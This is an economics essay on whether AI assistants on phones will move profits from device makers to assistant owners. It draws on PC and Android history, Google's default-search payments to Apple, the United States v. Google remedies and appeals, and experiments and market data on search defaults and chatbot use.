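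Spolsky thinks software can commoditise hardware much more easily than hardware can commoditise software. A small piece of code can hide the differences between two machines, but people who change programs have to change their habits. He moved hard drives from IBM computers into Dells without trouble, yet he wouldn't switch to a browser he otherwise liked because he was used to a keyboard shortcut in his old one. An assistant that takes the same spoken requests on every phone is close to the small piece of code he describes.

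Spolsky's advice works only if customers can switch between versions of the complement with almost no effort or expense, and if the company's own product stays hard to replace. His cautionary example is Sun, a computer maker that gave away software to make it a commodity, but also promoted the Java language, which let programs run on anybody's hardware. Sun was therefore helping to commoditise hardware, its own source of income, as well as software.

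In a 2004 talk reprinted in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued that profit goes to the layer that isn't yet good enough for its users. When computers were too slow and unreliable, a company that designed all the parts together could make a better one, and IBM took 95% of the industry's profit with 70% of the market. Once computers were good enough for most people, buyers stopped paying extra for improvements and makers could assemble standard parts. If Compaq added a faster processor to beat Dell, Dell could buy the same one. Profit moved to Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system, which still limited performance.

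In Christensen's theory, profit moves to another layer only when a product has become better than most buyers need, its parts connect in standard ways, and people still want improvement in the other layer. Phones and assistants seem to meet these conditions, since owners keep their phones for years and assistants still make obvious mistakes. Under this theory, the profit should now be moving to assistants.

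The theory has a poor record on phones, however. In the same talk, Christensen predicted that Motorola and Nokia would make money by selling chips and an operating system to "a thousand Chinese assemblers". Chinese phone makers did emerge, but they chose Google's operating system and other companies' chips. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* lists other failed predictions, including one in 2007 that the iPhone wouldn't succeed. Ben Thompson argues there that the theory describes business buyers, who compare specifications and prices and often don't use the product themselves. Businesses bought about 75% of PCs in the 1990s. People who choose their own phones care about how pleasant they are to use, and a phone can never be too pleasant to use. Thompson's objection is convincing for past phones, but less so if the assistant becomes most of what people experience when they use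 a phone.

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece starts from inventors who fail to profit from their inventions, such as EMI, the British company that developed the CAT scanner. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973 and was out of the business within eight years. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which General Electric already offered and EMI was badly placed to provide. Competitors could also copy the machine's essential features. The collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to find a rescuer in 1979, the year its engineer shared a Nobel Prize.

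According to Teece, when rivals can easily imitate an invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to sell it. An inventor does better if the invention is hard to copy and many suppliers offer the other assets. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, calls the scarce asset a bottleneck and adds that it can change over time. Several companies now have good assistants, so by his reasoning the profit should go to whoever controls access to users, which on an iPhone means Apple. If one assistant became much better than the others and ran equally well on any phone, the profit should go to its owner instead.

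Teece doubts that Cournot's model matters much in practice. He thinks markets seldom stay stable long enough for sellers to find the "right" prices, and he points out that competition among PC makers kept computers cheap despite the dominance of Microsoft and Intel. But that competition removed the PC makers' profit and left Microsoft's and Intel's in place, much as the model predicts. His objection is a good reason to distrust the model's exact figures, but not its prediction of the direction in which profit moves.

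### IBM-compatible PCs

IBM launched its PC in 1981 with an Intel processor and Microsoft's operating system. Teece cites IBM's estimate that outside companies had produced at least 3,000 hardware and software products for it by mid-1983. IBM had written the code that connected the operating system to the hardware, but this was fairly simple to do, and other companies soon made legal copies of the machine. Teece, writing as the copies spread, thought IBM must still have earned an attractive return.

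Any such return was short-lived. IBM lost more than $1 billion on PCs in 1998 and another $965 million between 2001 and 2004, according to Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues. In 2004, Microsoft and Intel together made more than $15 billion in net profit, while the three largest PC makers, Dell, HP and IBM, made about $2.5 billion from PCs. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts everything Microsoft and Intel sold, including Office and server chips. Even so, only Dell made much money from PCs, and it was known more for low costs and quick delivery than for better machines.

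Intel and Microsoft also worked to keep their own layers scarce. Intel's early customers insisted on a second supplier, so Intel shared its designs with AMD, a smaller chip company. Intel ended the arrangement in 1985, which led to a decade of litigation. But Microsoft wanted AMD to stay close behind Intel. In the mid-1990s, Intel developed MMX, a set of 57 new processor instructions for sound and video, and planned to spend $250 million on promoting it and on software that used it. Microsoft refused to support MMX in Windows until Intel agreed to license it to AMD for free.

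MMX illustrates a risk for any device maker that hopes to profit because a shared assistant runs better on its hardware. The assistant's owner could refuse to support a special microphone or chip until rival phones had something similar. Refusing would also make the assistant work less well on that phone than it could, so it is most likely when the phone maker needs the assistant more than the assistant's owner needs the phone maker.

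Apple sold its own computers with its own operating system, so it avoided commoditisation, but it still nearly went out of business, losing about $1 billion in its 1997 financial year. Thompson thinks the Macintosh had survived on its ease of use and that its steep decline began when Windows 95 became good enough. Developers also had less reason to write software for the Mac, because they had more customers on Windows. A device maker can keep a distinctive product, and even a high price, and still lose buyers to the system that other makers share.

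### Android phones

Google let phone makers use Android for free and made its money mainly from advertising. This is close to the case in the last row of the table, where phones are cheap, the shared software is free and its owner earns more with every extra user.

Anyone can use Android's open-source code, but a phone maker needs a licence from Google to include the Google Play app store and Google's other apps. The European Commission described the licence terms in July 2018, when it fined Google €4.34 billion for breaking competition law. A maker that wanted Google Play also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. If it installed Google's apps on any of its phones, it couldn't sell any device running a version of Android that Google hadn't approved. The Commission found evidence that this restriction had stopped several large makers from selling devices with Fire OS, Amazon's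 version of Android. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022.

Google could give away Android, which others could copy, because it kept control of the app store, which was much harder to replace. Phone makers paid no licence fee but accepted restrictions on their choices in return. After the European Commission's 2018 antitrust decision, Google began charging for its apps on phones sold in Europe, and press reports put the highest fee at $40 a device.

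Samsung tried to reduce its dependence on Android by developing Tizen, a Linux-based operating system, with Intel and other partners. In 2014 it announced a Tizen phone for Russia, but then postponed the launch because it said it needed more time to expand the range of apps and services. The first Tizen phone sold to the public cost about $90 and went on sale in India in January 2015. Samsung released its last Tizen phone in 2017, and in 2021 it moved its new watches to a system built with Google, although its televisions still use Tizen.

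Tizen probably failed on phones because it had too few apps to attract buyers, and developers had little reason to write apps for so few users. Google's ban on unapproved versions of Android can't explain the failure, because Tizen wasn't a version of Android. Samsung was the world's largest phone maker at the time. If it couldn't replace a shared layer that apps depended on, a smaller maker has little hope of doing so.

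Samsung still made large profits despite sharing Android with other phone makers. In 2013 the division that makes its phones reported an operating profit of about 25 trillion won (roughly $23 billion), or 18% of its sales. In January 2016 a lawyer for the software company Oracle, which was suing Google, told an American court that Android had earned Google $22 billion in profit since 2008. Oracle had a strong incentive to make the figure large, but if it was even roughly right, Samsung had made as much from phones in one year as Google had made from Android in about seven.

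Samsung's success was hard to repeat. The division's profit fell to less than 15 trillion won in 2014, when Chinese makers were selling similar phones for less and Apple introduced larger iPhones. The investment bank Canaccord Genuity estimated that Apple took 92% of the leading smartphone makers' operating profit in the first quarter of 2015 and Samsung took 15%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other makers lost money. Apple still led by a wide margin in the first quarter of 2026, with $57.0 billion of phone makers' $107.5 billion in wholesale revenue, according to TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026).

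Most Android makers therefore ended up much like the PC makers, but Apple did far better than it had with the Mac. Thompson's point about people who buy for themselves explains part of the difference. Developers also kept writing apps for the iPhone, whereas many had neglected the Mac. Teece adds that Apple's income from apps and music can help make up for competing with a free operating system.

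Both histories support the prediction that makers who share their most important software with rivals will struggle unless they have some other advantage, such as Dell's low costs or Samsung's size. They are less help in predicting what will happen to Apple, because Apple kept its own operating system while its rivals shared Windows or Android, whereas ChatGPT works on both iPhones and Galaxy phones.

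### How far an assistant resembles an operating system

In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) compare the software that runs AI agents to an operating system, because it schedules tasks, controls permissions and manages resources. They caution that these similarities don't make it an operating system. Their comparison is also about engineering, whereas Microsoft's profits came less from scheduling tasks than from the programs that needed Windows.

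Phone apps mostly don't need an assistant in that way. A banking app works even if its owner never uses Siri. When developers do connect an app to assistants, they can use common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Lin and colleagues compare to the standard connections between a computer and its accessories. The app can then work with any assistant that supports the standard, so its developer doesn't depend on one company. That would change if developers built services that existed only inside a particular assistant, which Gurman expects some of today's apps to become. A device maker would find it much harder to replace an assistant with thousands of such services, for the same reason that Tizen couldn't replace Android.

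People can also run several assistants on one phone, while a PC normally runs one operating system at a time. Economists call using competing services side by side *multi-homing*. Teece (2018) argues that one platform tends to take the whole market when economies of scale are large, multi-homing is difficult and specialised rivals offer nothing distinctive. Assistants may well have large economies of scale, since they are expensive to develop. But multi-homing seems easy, since trying another assistant takes only a download. Even so, someone with three assistants on a phone may use only one, because it has accumulated memory of them.

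An assistant's owner also gains power over a device maker when customers know the assistant's name. PC buyers could see whose software and processor they were getting, and from 1991 Intel helped pay for PC makers' advertisements if they carried its "Intel Inside" logo. A maker that dropped Windows or Intel would have had to explain why. ChatGPT on an iPhone and Gemini on a Galaxy have the same advantage, because users ask for them by name. Google has no such advantage when its model is used inside Siri, because most people would notice Apple switching to another company's model only if the answers got better or worse.

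## Why Google pays phone makers for default search

Google Search is an older example of a service that competing phones share, and it works much the same way on an iPhone as on a Galaxy. For about twenty years Google has paid device makers, Apple above all, to be the default search engine on their devices, so the shared service didn't take profit away from them.

When an iPhone owner types "running shoes" into Safari, Apple's browser, the request goes to Google unless the owner has chosen another search engine. Google shows ads with the results and charges the advertiser when the owner clicks on one. It passes part of that money to Apple as a *revenue share*, which Apple spends almost nothing to earn.

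### What Google pays

Google paid its distributors (device makers, mobile carriers and browser companies) more than $26 billion in 2021, according to Amit Mehta, the federal judge who heard the American government's case against the company (*United States v. Google LLC*, 2025). This was a little under a fifth of the $146 billion Google earned from advertising that year.

Most of the money went to Apple. Mehta found in 2024 that Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, about a sixth of Apple's operating profit. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, dates roughly the same sum to 2021, which would leave only about $6 billion of that year's payments for Samsung, the other Android makers, the carriers and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Kevin Murphy, an economist testifying for Google, disclosed in November 2023 that Apple gets 36% of the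 revenue from searches in Safari. If the $20 billion and 36% figures are both right, those searches earned Google about $56 billion in a year.

Later figures are scarce. Gurman's December 2026 figure of about $20 billion a year comes to about $13 for every iPhone in use. Mehta thought the total for all distributors had probably grown since 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes only one total for what it pays to acquire traffic, which also includes payments to websites that carry Google's ads. That total rose from about $46 billion in 2021 to about $55 billion in 2024.

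### The default as an auction

A phone's owner can change its search engine in less than a minute. Hovenkamp points out that Google's payments therefore make sense only if many people never do.

Chen and Schwartz (2025), in *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions*, treat the default as something a device maker sells to the highest bidder. A search company should bid at most the profit it would gain by taking the default from its rival. Nearly everyone uses a search engine, so both bidders would gain the same number of users. They bid different amounts because they earn different amounts from each user.

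Suppose Google earns $50 a year from each user and a rival earns $30. Of every 100 phone owners, 35 use whichever search engine comes with the phone, and the other 65 use their favourite regardless. The default is then worth 0.35 × $50 = $17.50 a year per owner to Google and 0.35 × $30 = $10.50 to the rival. Google wins the default by paying the phone maker slightly more than $10.50 per owner, and keeps the remaining $7 or so.

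If the default moves a share $m$ of users, and the losing bidder would have earned $r$ from each of them, the payment is about $m \times r$ per user. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Case | Google earns per user | Rival earns per user | Users the default moves | Google's top bid | Rival's top bid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 | $30 | 35% | $17.50 | $10.50 | about $10.50 |
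| More users switch back | $50 | $30 | 10% | $5 | $3 | about $3 |
| Rival earns more | $50 | $45 | 35% | $17.50 | $15.75 | about $15.75 |
| No serious rival | $50 | $0 | 35% | $17.50 | $0 | close to $0 |

Google's earnings determine whether it wins, but if it wins, they don't affect the price it pays. A device maker should therefore want a strong second bidder and customers who rarely change their settings. The $50 and $30 are invented, so the $10.50 in the starting case is not evidence for the theory, even though it is fairly close to the $13 per iPhone that Apple actually receives.

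A small nuisance can move a lot of users if search engines improve with use. Hovenkamp's equations for demand imply that the default moves a share

$$m = \frac{\sigma}{t - \eta},$$

where $\sigma$ is the cost of switching, $t$ is the strength of users' tastes for one search engine over the other, and $\eta$ is how much better a search engine would become if it went from having no users to having all of them. (The formula holds before the companies adjust their advertising, and only while $t$ is larger than $\eta$.) Let switching cost each user $2 worth of trouble and let $t$ be $20. Without any learning, the default moves 10% of users. If $\eta$ is $14, it moves 33%. The users who stay put make the default engine better and its rival worse, which persuades more users to stay.

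The stronger company usually wins the auction. Hovenkamp proves that it always does under the assumptions of his model, because the leader gains more from protecting its lead than its rival gains from catching up. Chen and Schwartz find an exception. If switching is easy for most users, making the better product the default can force both companies to show fewer ads. Their combined profit may then be higher with the weaker product as the default, in which case the weaker company bids more. Switching between assistants is fairly easy, so the best assistant might lose an auction for the default on a phone. A device maker can refuse the highest bid for its customers' sake, which is roughly how Apple describes its choice of search engine.

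Chen and Schwartz also find that whichever company wins the default position will usually treat users slightly worse than its rival does. It can show more ads or collect more data because some users won't bother to switch. The device maker is in effect paid for this inertia, and it could lose some goodwill if the default annoys its customers.

### An assistant that people ask for by name

The second row of the table is bad news for device makers hoping to replace search income with payments from AI companies. If people care enough about an assistant to install it themselves, its owner gains little from making it the default. If each user is worth $50 and the assistant would lose only 2% of its users without the default, the owner should bid no more than $1 per user.

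Mehta's findings on the AI market fit this reasoning, although the numbers are from early 2025. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, and most of its users had to seek it out. Google counted about 1.2 billion ChatGPT queries a day the following March, against 140 million for its own Gemini app and 30 million for Perplexity. Perplexity got Motorola to install its app on new phones, but without a place on the home screen or a wake phrase. Google was paying Samsung to carry Gemini. The companies that trailed ChatGPT had more to gain from placement, and they sought it, as the auction predicts. But OpenAI also made an agreement with Apple, so even the market leader saw some value in a place on the phone.

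An assistant's memory should further reduce the value of being the default, because long-standing users will want to keep the same assistant on a new phone. New users have no history to bring, so an assistant company might pay well to be the default on a phone sold mainly to them.

### Apple's other source of bargaining power

Google pays Apple 36 cents of every dollar it earns from searches in Safari. Without the default, it would keep the whole dollar, but only from people who switched back to Google. The deal is therefore worthwhile if losing the default would cut that revenue by more than 36%. In an internal estimate that emerged in the case, Google put the likely loss at 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple devices. Google seems to pay well below what the default is worth to it, as expected in an auction where the winner only has to outbid the runner-up.

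The runner-up was weak, however. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified in the first trial that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. If Google believed this, the auction should have looked like the last row of the table, and Apple should have received very little. So Apple probably had another way to pressure Google.

Hovenkamp discusses the possibility that Apple could have built its own search engine. Suppose Google would earn $50 a user without Apple as a competitor. If Apple entered, both companies would have to show fewer ads to attract users, and Google might earn $30 and Apple $10. Google would lose $20 a user, so both do better if Google pays Apple, say, $15 and Apple stays out. In Hovenkamp's model, search companies' total profit is always higher under monopoly, so a deal that benefits both is always possible.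 He doubts that the law should object unless Apple promises to hold back its own search engine.

Device makers can make the same threat with assistants, and it is more believable from a company whose own assistant already works. Siri may give Apple considerable leverage in negotiations even if many iPhone owners prefer ChatGPT.

### Whether the money makes phones cheaper

In the pricing model, competing makers pass on to buyers a cost they all share, so they should also pass on income they all receive. If Google paid every maker $40 for each phone sold, competition would lower the price of every phone by $40 and leave profits unchanged.

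Hovenkamp doubts that search payments lower phone prices in this way, because most phone sales don't change what the maker receives. Someone who replaces an old iPhone with a new one searches about as much as before, so Apple earns nothing extra from Google on that sale and the search money gives it no reason to cut the price. Only a buyer who switches from another brand brings new search income. Hovenkamp also cites research that found no effect on phone sales in countries where phones had to offer a list of search engines instead of a default.

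Mehta was more worried and listed higher phone prices among the possible results of stopping the payments, though he said he couldn't predict them with any certainty. Hovenkamp's reasoning seems right for Apple, which sells so many phones to people who already own an iPhone. Apple also receives far more than its rivals, and a maker can keep part of any advantage its rivals lack. Some of the money may well reach buyers of Android phones, because many Android brands have thin margins and win most of their customers from one another.

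### *United States v. Google*

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its default agreements in October 2020. In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken American competition law by using exclusive agreements to protect its monopolies in search and in the text ads shown with search results. About half of all searches in the United States went through defaults covered by these agreements. Google's share of searches grew from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, when it was nearly 95% on mobile devices. The agreements kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve, and Google used its profits to pay for the next round of agreements. Mehta also accepted that Google had the best search engine and had built it through years of good engineering.

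AI had changed the case by the time he held hearings on remedies in spring 2025. No witness in the first trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search, whereas the first witness at the new hearings made them the main subject. Mehta's remedies opinion of 2 September 2025 therefore covers Google's assistants as well as its search engine. Google may no longer

- require a device maker to install or promote Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app in return for the Play Store or any other Google app;
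- pay for the placement of one of these products only if the maker also places another;
- make payments depend on keeping any of them on a device for more than a year;
- stop a partner from carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

Samsung can therefore put another company's assistant on a Galaxy beside Google Search without losing the Play Store or its search income.

Mehta's final judgment, entered on 5 December 2025, runs for six years and requires each default agreement to end within a year of signing. The government and Google had disagreed about which AI products it should cover, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains. The government's definition would have included AI features of Gmail and Google Photos, while Google's might have missed any new product that wasn't a mobile app. Mehta chose to cover products that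 have answering questions on a wide range of subjects among their main functions, so a new name wouldn't exempt Google's next assistant from the ban on exclusivity.

Yearly agreements let rivals bid every year, which should help phone makers when several companies want the default. They also make the income less secure. If phone owners begin to install the apps they prefer, the maker has to accept a lower price at the next renewal instead of collecting the old price for several more years.

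### Why Mehta let the payments continue

The government wanted to ban all of Google's payments for defaults. Mehta agreed that a ban might open the market, but he refused to impose one because it would likely harm device makers, carriers and browser companies.

His reasoning follows the auction closely. If Google couldn't pay, a device maker could keep Google as its default and receive nothing. Google would then get nearly the same searches for much less money, saving tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone. Or the maker could sell the default to a weaker search engine, which would pay less because it no longer had to outbid Google, and would lose users who switched back to Google. Hovenkamp's model supports the claim that the rival would pay less, since banning one company from paying lowers what the other is willing to pay. In the starting case, the rival's $10.50 is what it gains if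 it has the default instead of Google. Compared with a phone that has no default, the gain might be only half as large, in which case the rival would bid at most $5.25.

Cue testified that the loss would reduce Apple's ability to create new products and add features to its operating systems. He also said Apple had to pick "what's best for our customers, and today, that is still Google." The second statement helped both sides, because it supports Google's claim to have won on quality but also suggests that Google would keep the iPhone default, at least for a while, even if it paid nothing.

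Mehta added that AI had made the payments easier to accept. Investors had once avoided search companies but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with Google for defaults. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

The evidence that AI was already replacing search was weaker. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. Google responded that total searches from Apple devices were still growing. Both could be true if people were moving from Safari to Google's own app. Cue also suggested that AI could make search, and even the iPhone, obsolete, as 9to5Mac recounts. Apple had billions of dollars at stake in showing that Google faced new competition, so his forecasts deserve some caution. Mehta concluded only that AI products "may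 be having some impact" on search. He found that people still mostly used search engines for shopping searches, which are the ones advertisers pay for.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the ruling leaves in place the conduct at the centre of the case, because Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid everyone else. The objection is strong because the company that earns the most per user tends to win the auction, however often the device maker holds one. Mehta himself expected most distributors to stay with Google.

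### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, and the government and the states followed on 3 February, the day the remedies took effect.

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, Google argues in its opening brief that it won "fair and square" and that nobody has shown that Apple would have chosen a rival without the agreements. It also wants to stop AI companies such as OpenAI from getting the search data that the judgment orders it to share with competitors.

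The government's cross-appeal is only about the payments. In its brief, quoted in MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), the government argues that Mehta "committed one legal error" by never deciding whether restoring competition required banning them. The states say that without a ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The American Antitrust Institute (2026) has also asked the court to order a ban.

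Apple, Samsung, Motorola, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed briefs as outside parties. These filings appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), dated 21 October. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument at that date. The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

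If Google wins, exclusive multi-year agreements could return and give device makers a steadier income. A payment ban would threaten most of Apple's $20 billion at first. The damage might lessen later if AI companies not covered by the ban bid for the same place on the phone, but only if they could profit from people who keep the default assistant.

### Why search didn't commoditise the iPhone

In the pricing model, a shared service hurts the leading phone maker when it replaces something that only the leader had. Apple had no search engine, so Google Search replaced nothing of Apple's. The same reasoning partly applies to assistants, since few people have bought an iPhone for Siri. It would apply less well if Siri became good enough to sell phones and a shared assistant then caught up with it.

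Search is also a brief part of using a phone. It sends people to a website or an app, where they go back to tapping and scrolling on a device whose design they may have paid extra for. An assistant that acts inside apps can find a restaurant, book a table, add the booking to the calendar and message a friend without the owner opening anything. Such an assistant could threaten people's taste for a brand or their habits in a way search never did, so the history of search offers Apple little reassurance.

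How much search income Apple loses to assistants depends on what people ask them. Apple loses almost nothing if people ask an assistant to explain a poem, but it would lose about $2 billion a year if a tenth of the ad revenue from Safari searches disappeared. It would recover some of this from commissions on assistant subscriptions sold through the App Store.

However, Google Search needs little more from the device maker than a text box, while an assistant that acts inside apps needs *system-level access*, or permission to read the screen, use personal data and operate other apps. If only the default assistant gets this access, being the default is valuable even to a company whose users would install its app anyway, because the installed version can't do as much. In the example, the share of users the default moves might return from 10% to 25%, raising the payment from $3 to $7.50. A device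 maker could then earn more from an assistant's owner than the assistant's popularity would suggest, for as long as it can legally deny other assistants the same access.

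## Do people keep the assistant they are given?

The price of making an assistant the default depends on how many people keep it but would otherwise have used another.

Suppose a phone comes with Gemini, but its owner would be happier with Claude. She may know this but decide that changing the settings and moving her data isn't worth the trouble, which is a switching cost. She may never think about it. Or she may think about it and keep Gemini because she wrongly believes that Claude, which she has never tried, is worse. She keeps Gemini in each case, but the remedies differ. A *choice screen*, a menu that makes people pick a service when they set up a device, would draw her attention to the choice and save her from having to find the setting. But if she wrongly believes Claude is worse, the menu wouldn't correct that belief, and she would still pick Gemini.

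### An experiment with Google and Bing

The best evidence on these causes comes from search engines. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users from an online survey panel in spring 2024. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final results cover the 1,461 who met all the conditions and stayed for two months. Of these, 96% used Google at the start. The researchers divided the Google users at random into four groups.

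| Group | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | Made about 1% of searches on Bing, as before |
| Active Choice | Asked which search engine they wanted and guided them through the setting | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch Bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
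| Default Change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing still had 46% of their searches after two months |

Hardly any Google users switched to Bing when the researchers walked them through the settings, so there can't have been many who wanted Bing but had never got round to changing. The few participants who started on Bing were more likely to be using it by accident, since 14% of them moved to Google when they had to choose.

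Trying Bing had a much larger effect. After two weeks of using it, people in the Switch Bonus group faced the same choice as those in the Active Choice group, and a third of those who had switched to Bing decided to stay. Google users had evidently underrated Bing before they tried it. In an exit survey, 66% of the people who stayed said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

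In the Default Change group, which was not asked again, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week and 60% after two, and then declined more slowly. Of those who still used Bing at the end, 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Many people cared very little which search engine they used. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it 31% of searches, and offering $10 raised its share to 64%. But $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even though most people would accept $25 for a few minutes' work.

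Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, meaning that they never reconsider their search engine, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%. They put the switching cost at less than half a cent per fortnight. That seems too low, given that some people in the exit survey blamed the effort of changing back. The estimate rests mainly on the Active Choice group, where so few people wanted Bing that even a moderate switching cost would have deterred few of them. An assistant that remembers years of conversations would in any case be harder to leave than a search engine.

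### Simulating a different default

The model also predicts what would happen if Bing became the default on Chrome, Google's browser. The 34% who never reconsider would all use Bing. Of the remaining 66%, about 18% would prefer Bing once they had used it. Bing's share would be

$$0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.18 \approx 0.46,$$

compared with 1.3% now. The inattentive users hardly matter while Google is the default, because most of them would pick Google anyway. They matter a great deal when the default is something they wouldn't have picked.

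The next table covers the whole American desktop market, including users of Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is already the default. The last column is the researchers' estimate of how much better or worse off users would be.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | |
| Choice screen on Chrome | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but inertia remains | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
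| No switching costs, inattention or wrong beliefs | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Bing as the permanent default | 50.1% | −$72.93 |

A permanent Bing default would reduce Google's share far more than a choice screen would, but it would leave many people with a search engine they like less. Showing the choice screen after a trial period avoids most of that harm. In a more speculative simulation by Allcott and colleagues, giving Bing access to Google's search data didn't change Google's share.

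If Bing were the default on Chrome, Google would lose about 45% of its users there. That is less than the 60% to 80% of searches Google expected to lose on Apple devices, but more than the 36% revenue share it pays Apple.

Another part of the experiment bears on whether a device maker would lose users by shipping a mediocre default. The extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on every page for some of the people who had accepted $10 to use it. They noticed and rated Bing's quality lower. Yet Bing's share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect, although the true drop could be as large as nine points.

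These results all come from desktop browsers, because parts of the experiment couldn't run on phones. Allcott and colleagues think switching could be harder on mobile devices. The participants were also younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that tests phones directly. Nine of its 15 conditions use iPhones and six use desktop computers. Some iPhone users pick from a menu of five search engines, some get the same menu with Google listed last, and others get one without Google. In another condition, a small program changes the default to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, so participants don't have to find the setting. A follow-up checks whether the changes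 last. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design in September 2025, and they gave no results. The consent form for one stage, Princeton University's *Search Engine Engagement Study*, limits that stage to Safari users who mainly search with Google. It also asks them to remove the Google app, which offers an easy way round a changed default. The results may therefore overstate how strongly a default influences people who keep that app.

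### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Some governments have changed the rules for defaults on phones. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compared Google's search share before and after these changes with its share in countries where the rules stayed the same. Google lost less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but more than ten in both Russia and Turkey.

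In an earlier version of the paper, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) describe how the three policies differed. The European choice screen appeared only when somebody set up a new Android phone, so people who kept their old phones never saw it. Russia gave the choice to all Android users, and the menu included Yandex, a local search engine that Russians already knew well. Turkey's competition authority made Google drop contract terms that forced phone makers to use Google's search engine, but users there got no menu. Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones in Turkey, according to the online appendix to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*.

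European phone makers gained a similar freedom in 2018, when Google began licensing its search app separately from the Play Store, but Google's share didn't visibly change. Decarolis and colleagues suspect that revenue-share payments gave the makers enough reason to keep Google. The earlier version also estimates that showing the European menu on every Android phone would have reduced Google's share only modestly, by about three points.

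Before-and-after comparisons like these are more trustworthy than asking people what they would do. DuckDuckGo's *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* predicted that Google's share would fall by between 16% and 22%, based on tests in which 9,000 people in three countries used a mock menu on their phones. DuckDuckGo wanted regulators to require such menus, and it assumed that every smartphone user would see one. Even allowing for this, the gap between its forecast and the European result is large.

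A choice screen seems to do little for rivals that people don't know, while a phone maker that changes the default can move a lot of users. Google is both the usual default search engine and the best-known one, but the best-known assistant is ChatGPT, so a choice screen for assistants might well take users away from the phone's default.

### ChatGPT's users and Gemini's

ChatGPT became popular without being the default assistant on any major phone, although Siri has been able to pass questions to it since 2024. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% in 2025, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, also from Pew, gives 24% for Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's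 Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. These three are built into Android, Windows and WhatsApp, so people who use those products already have them but must seek out ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's lead has since narrowed by some measures. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that its share of the assistant market had fallen below that level. At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of users worldwide, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). Analysts attributed Gemini's growth to its presence in Google's other products.

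These percentages match each assistant's monthly users divided by the sum for all assistants, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall without anyone leaving it, and in May it had a record 1.1 billion monthly users. But EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports that between February and July the share of American consumers who prefer ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points to 33.7%, while Gemini's rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%.

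ChatGPT is much further ahead in how often people use it. The research firm Graphite estimated that it had more than 81% of the website and app sessions on six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Many people who use Gemini evidently don't open it often. But a count of website and app sessions may miss requests made through the phone's own controls, such as by holding down the power button on a Galaxy, which are the requests most likely to go to the default assistant.

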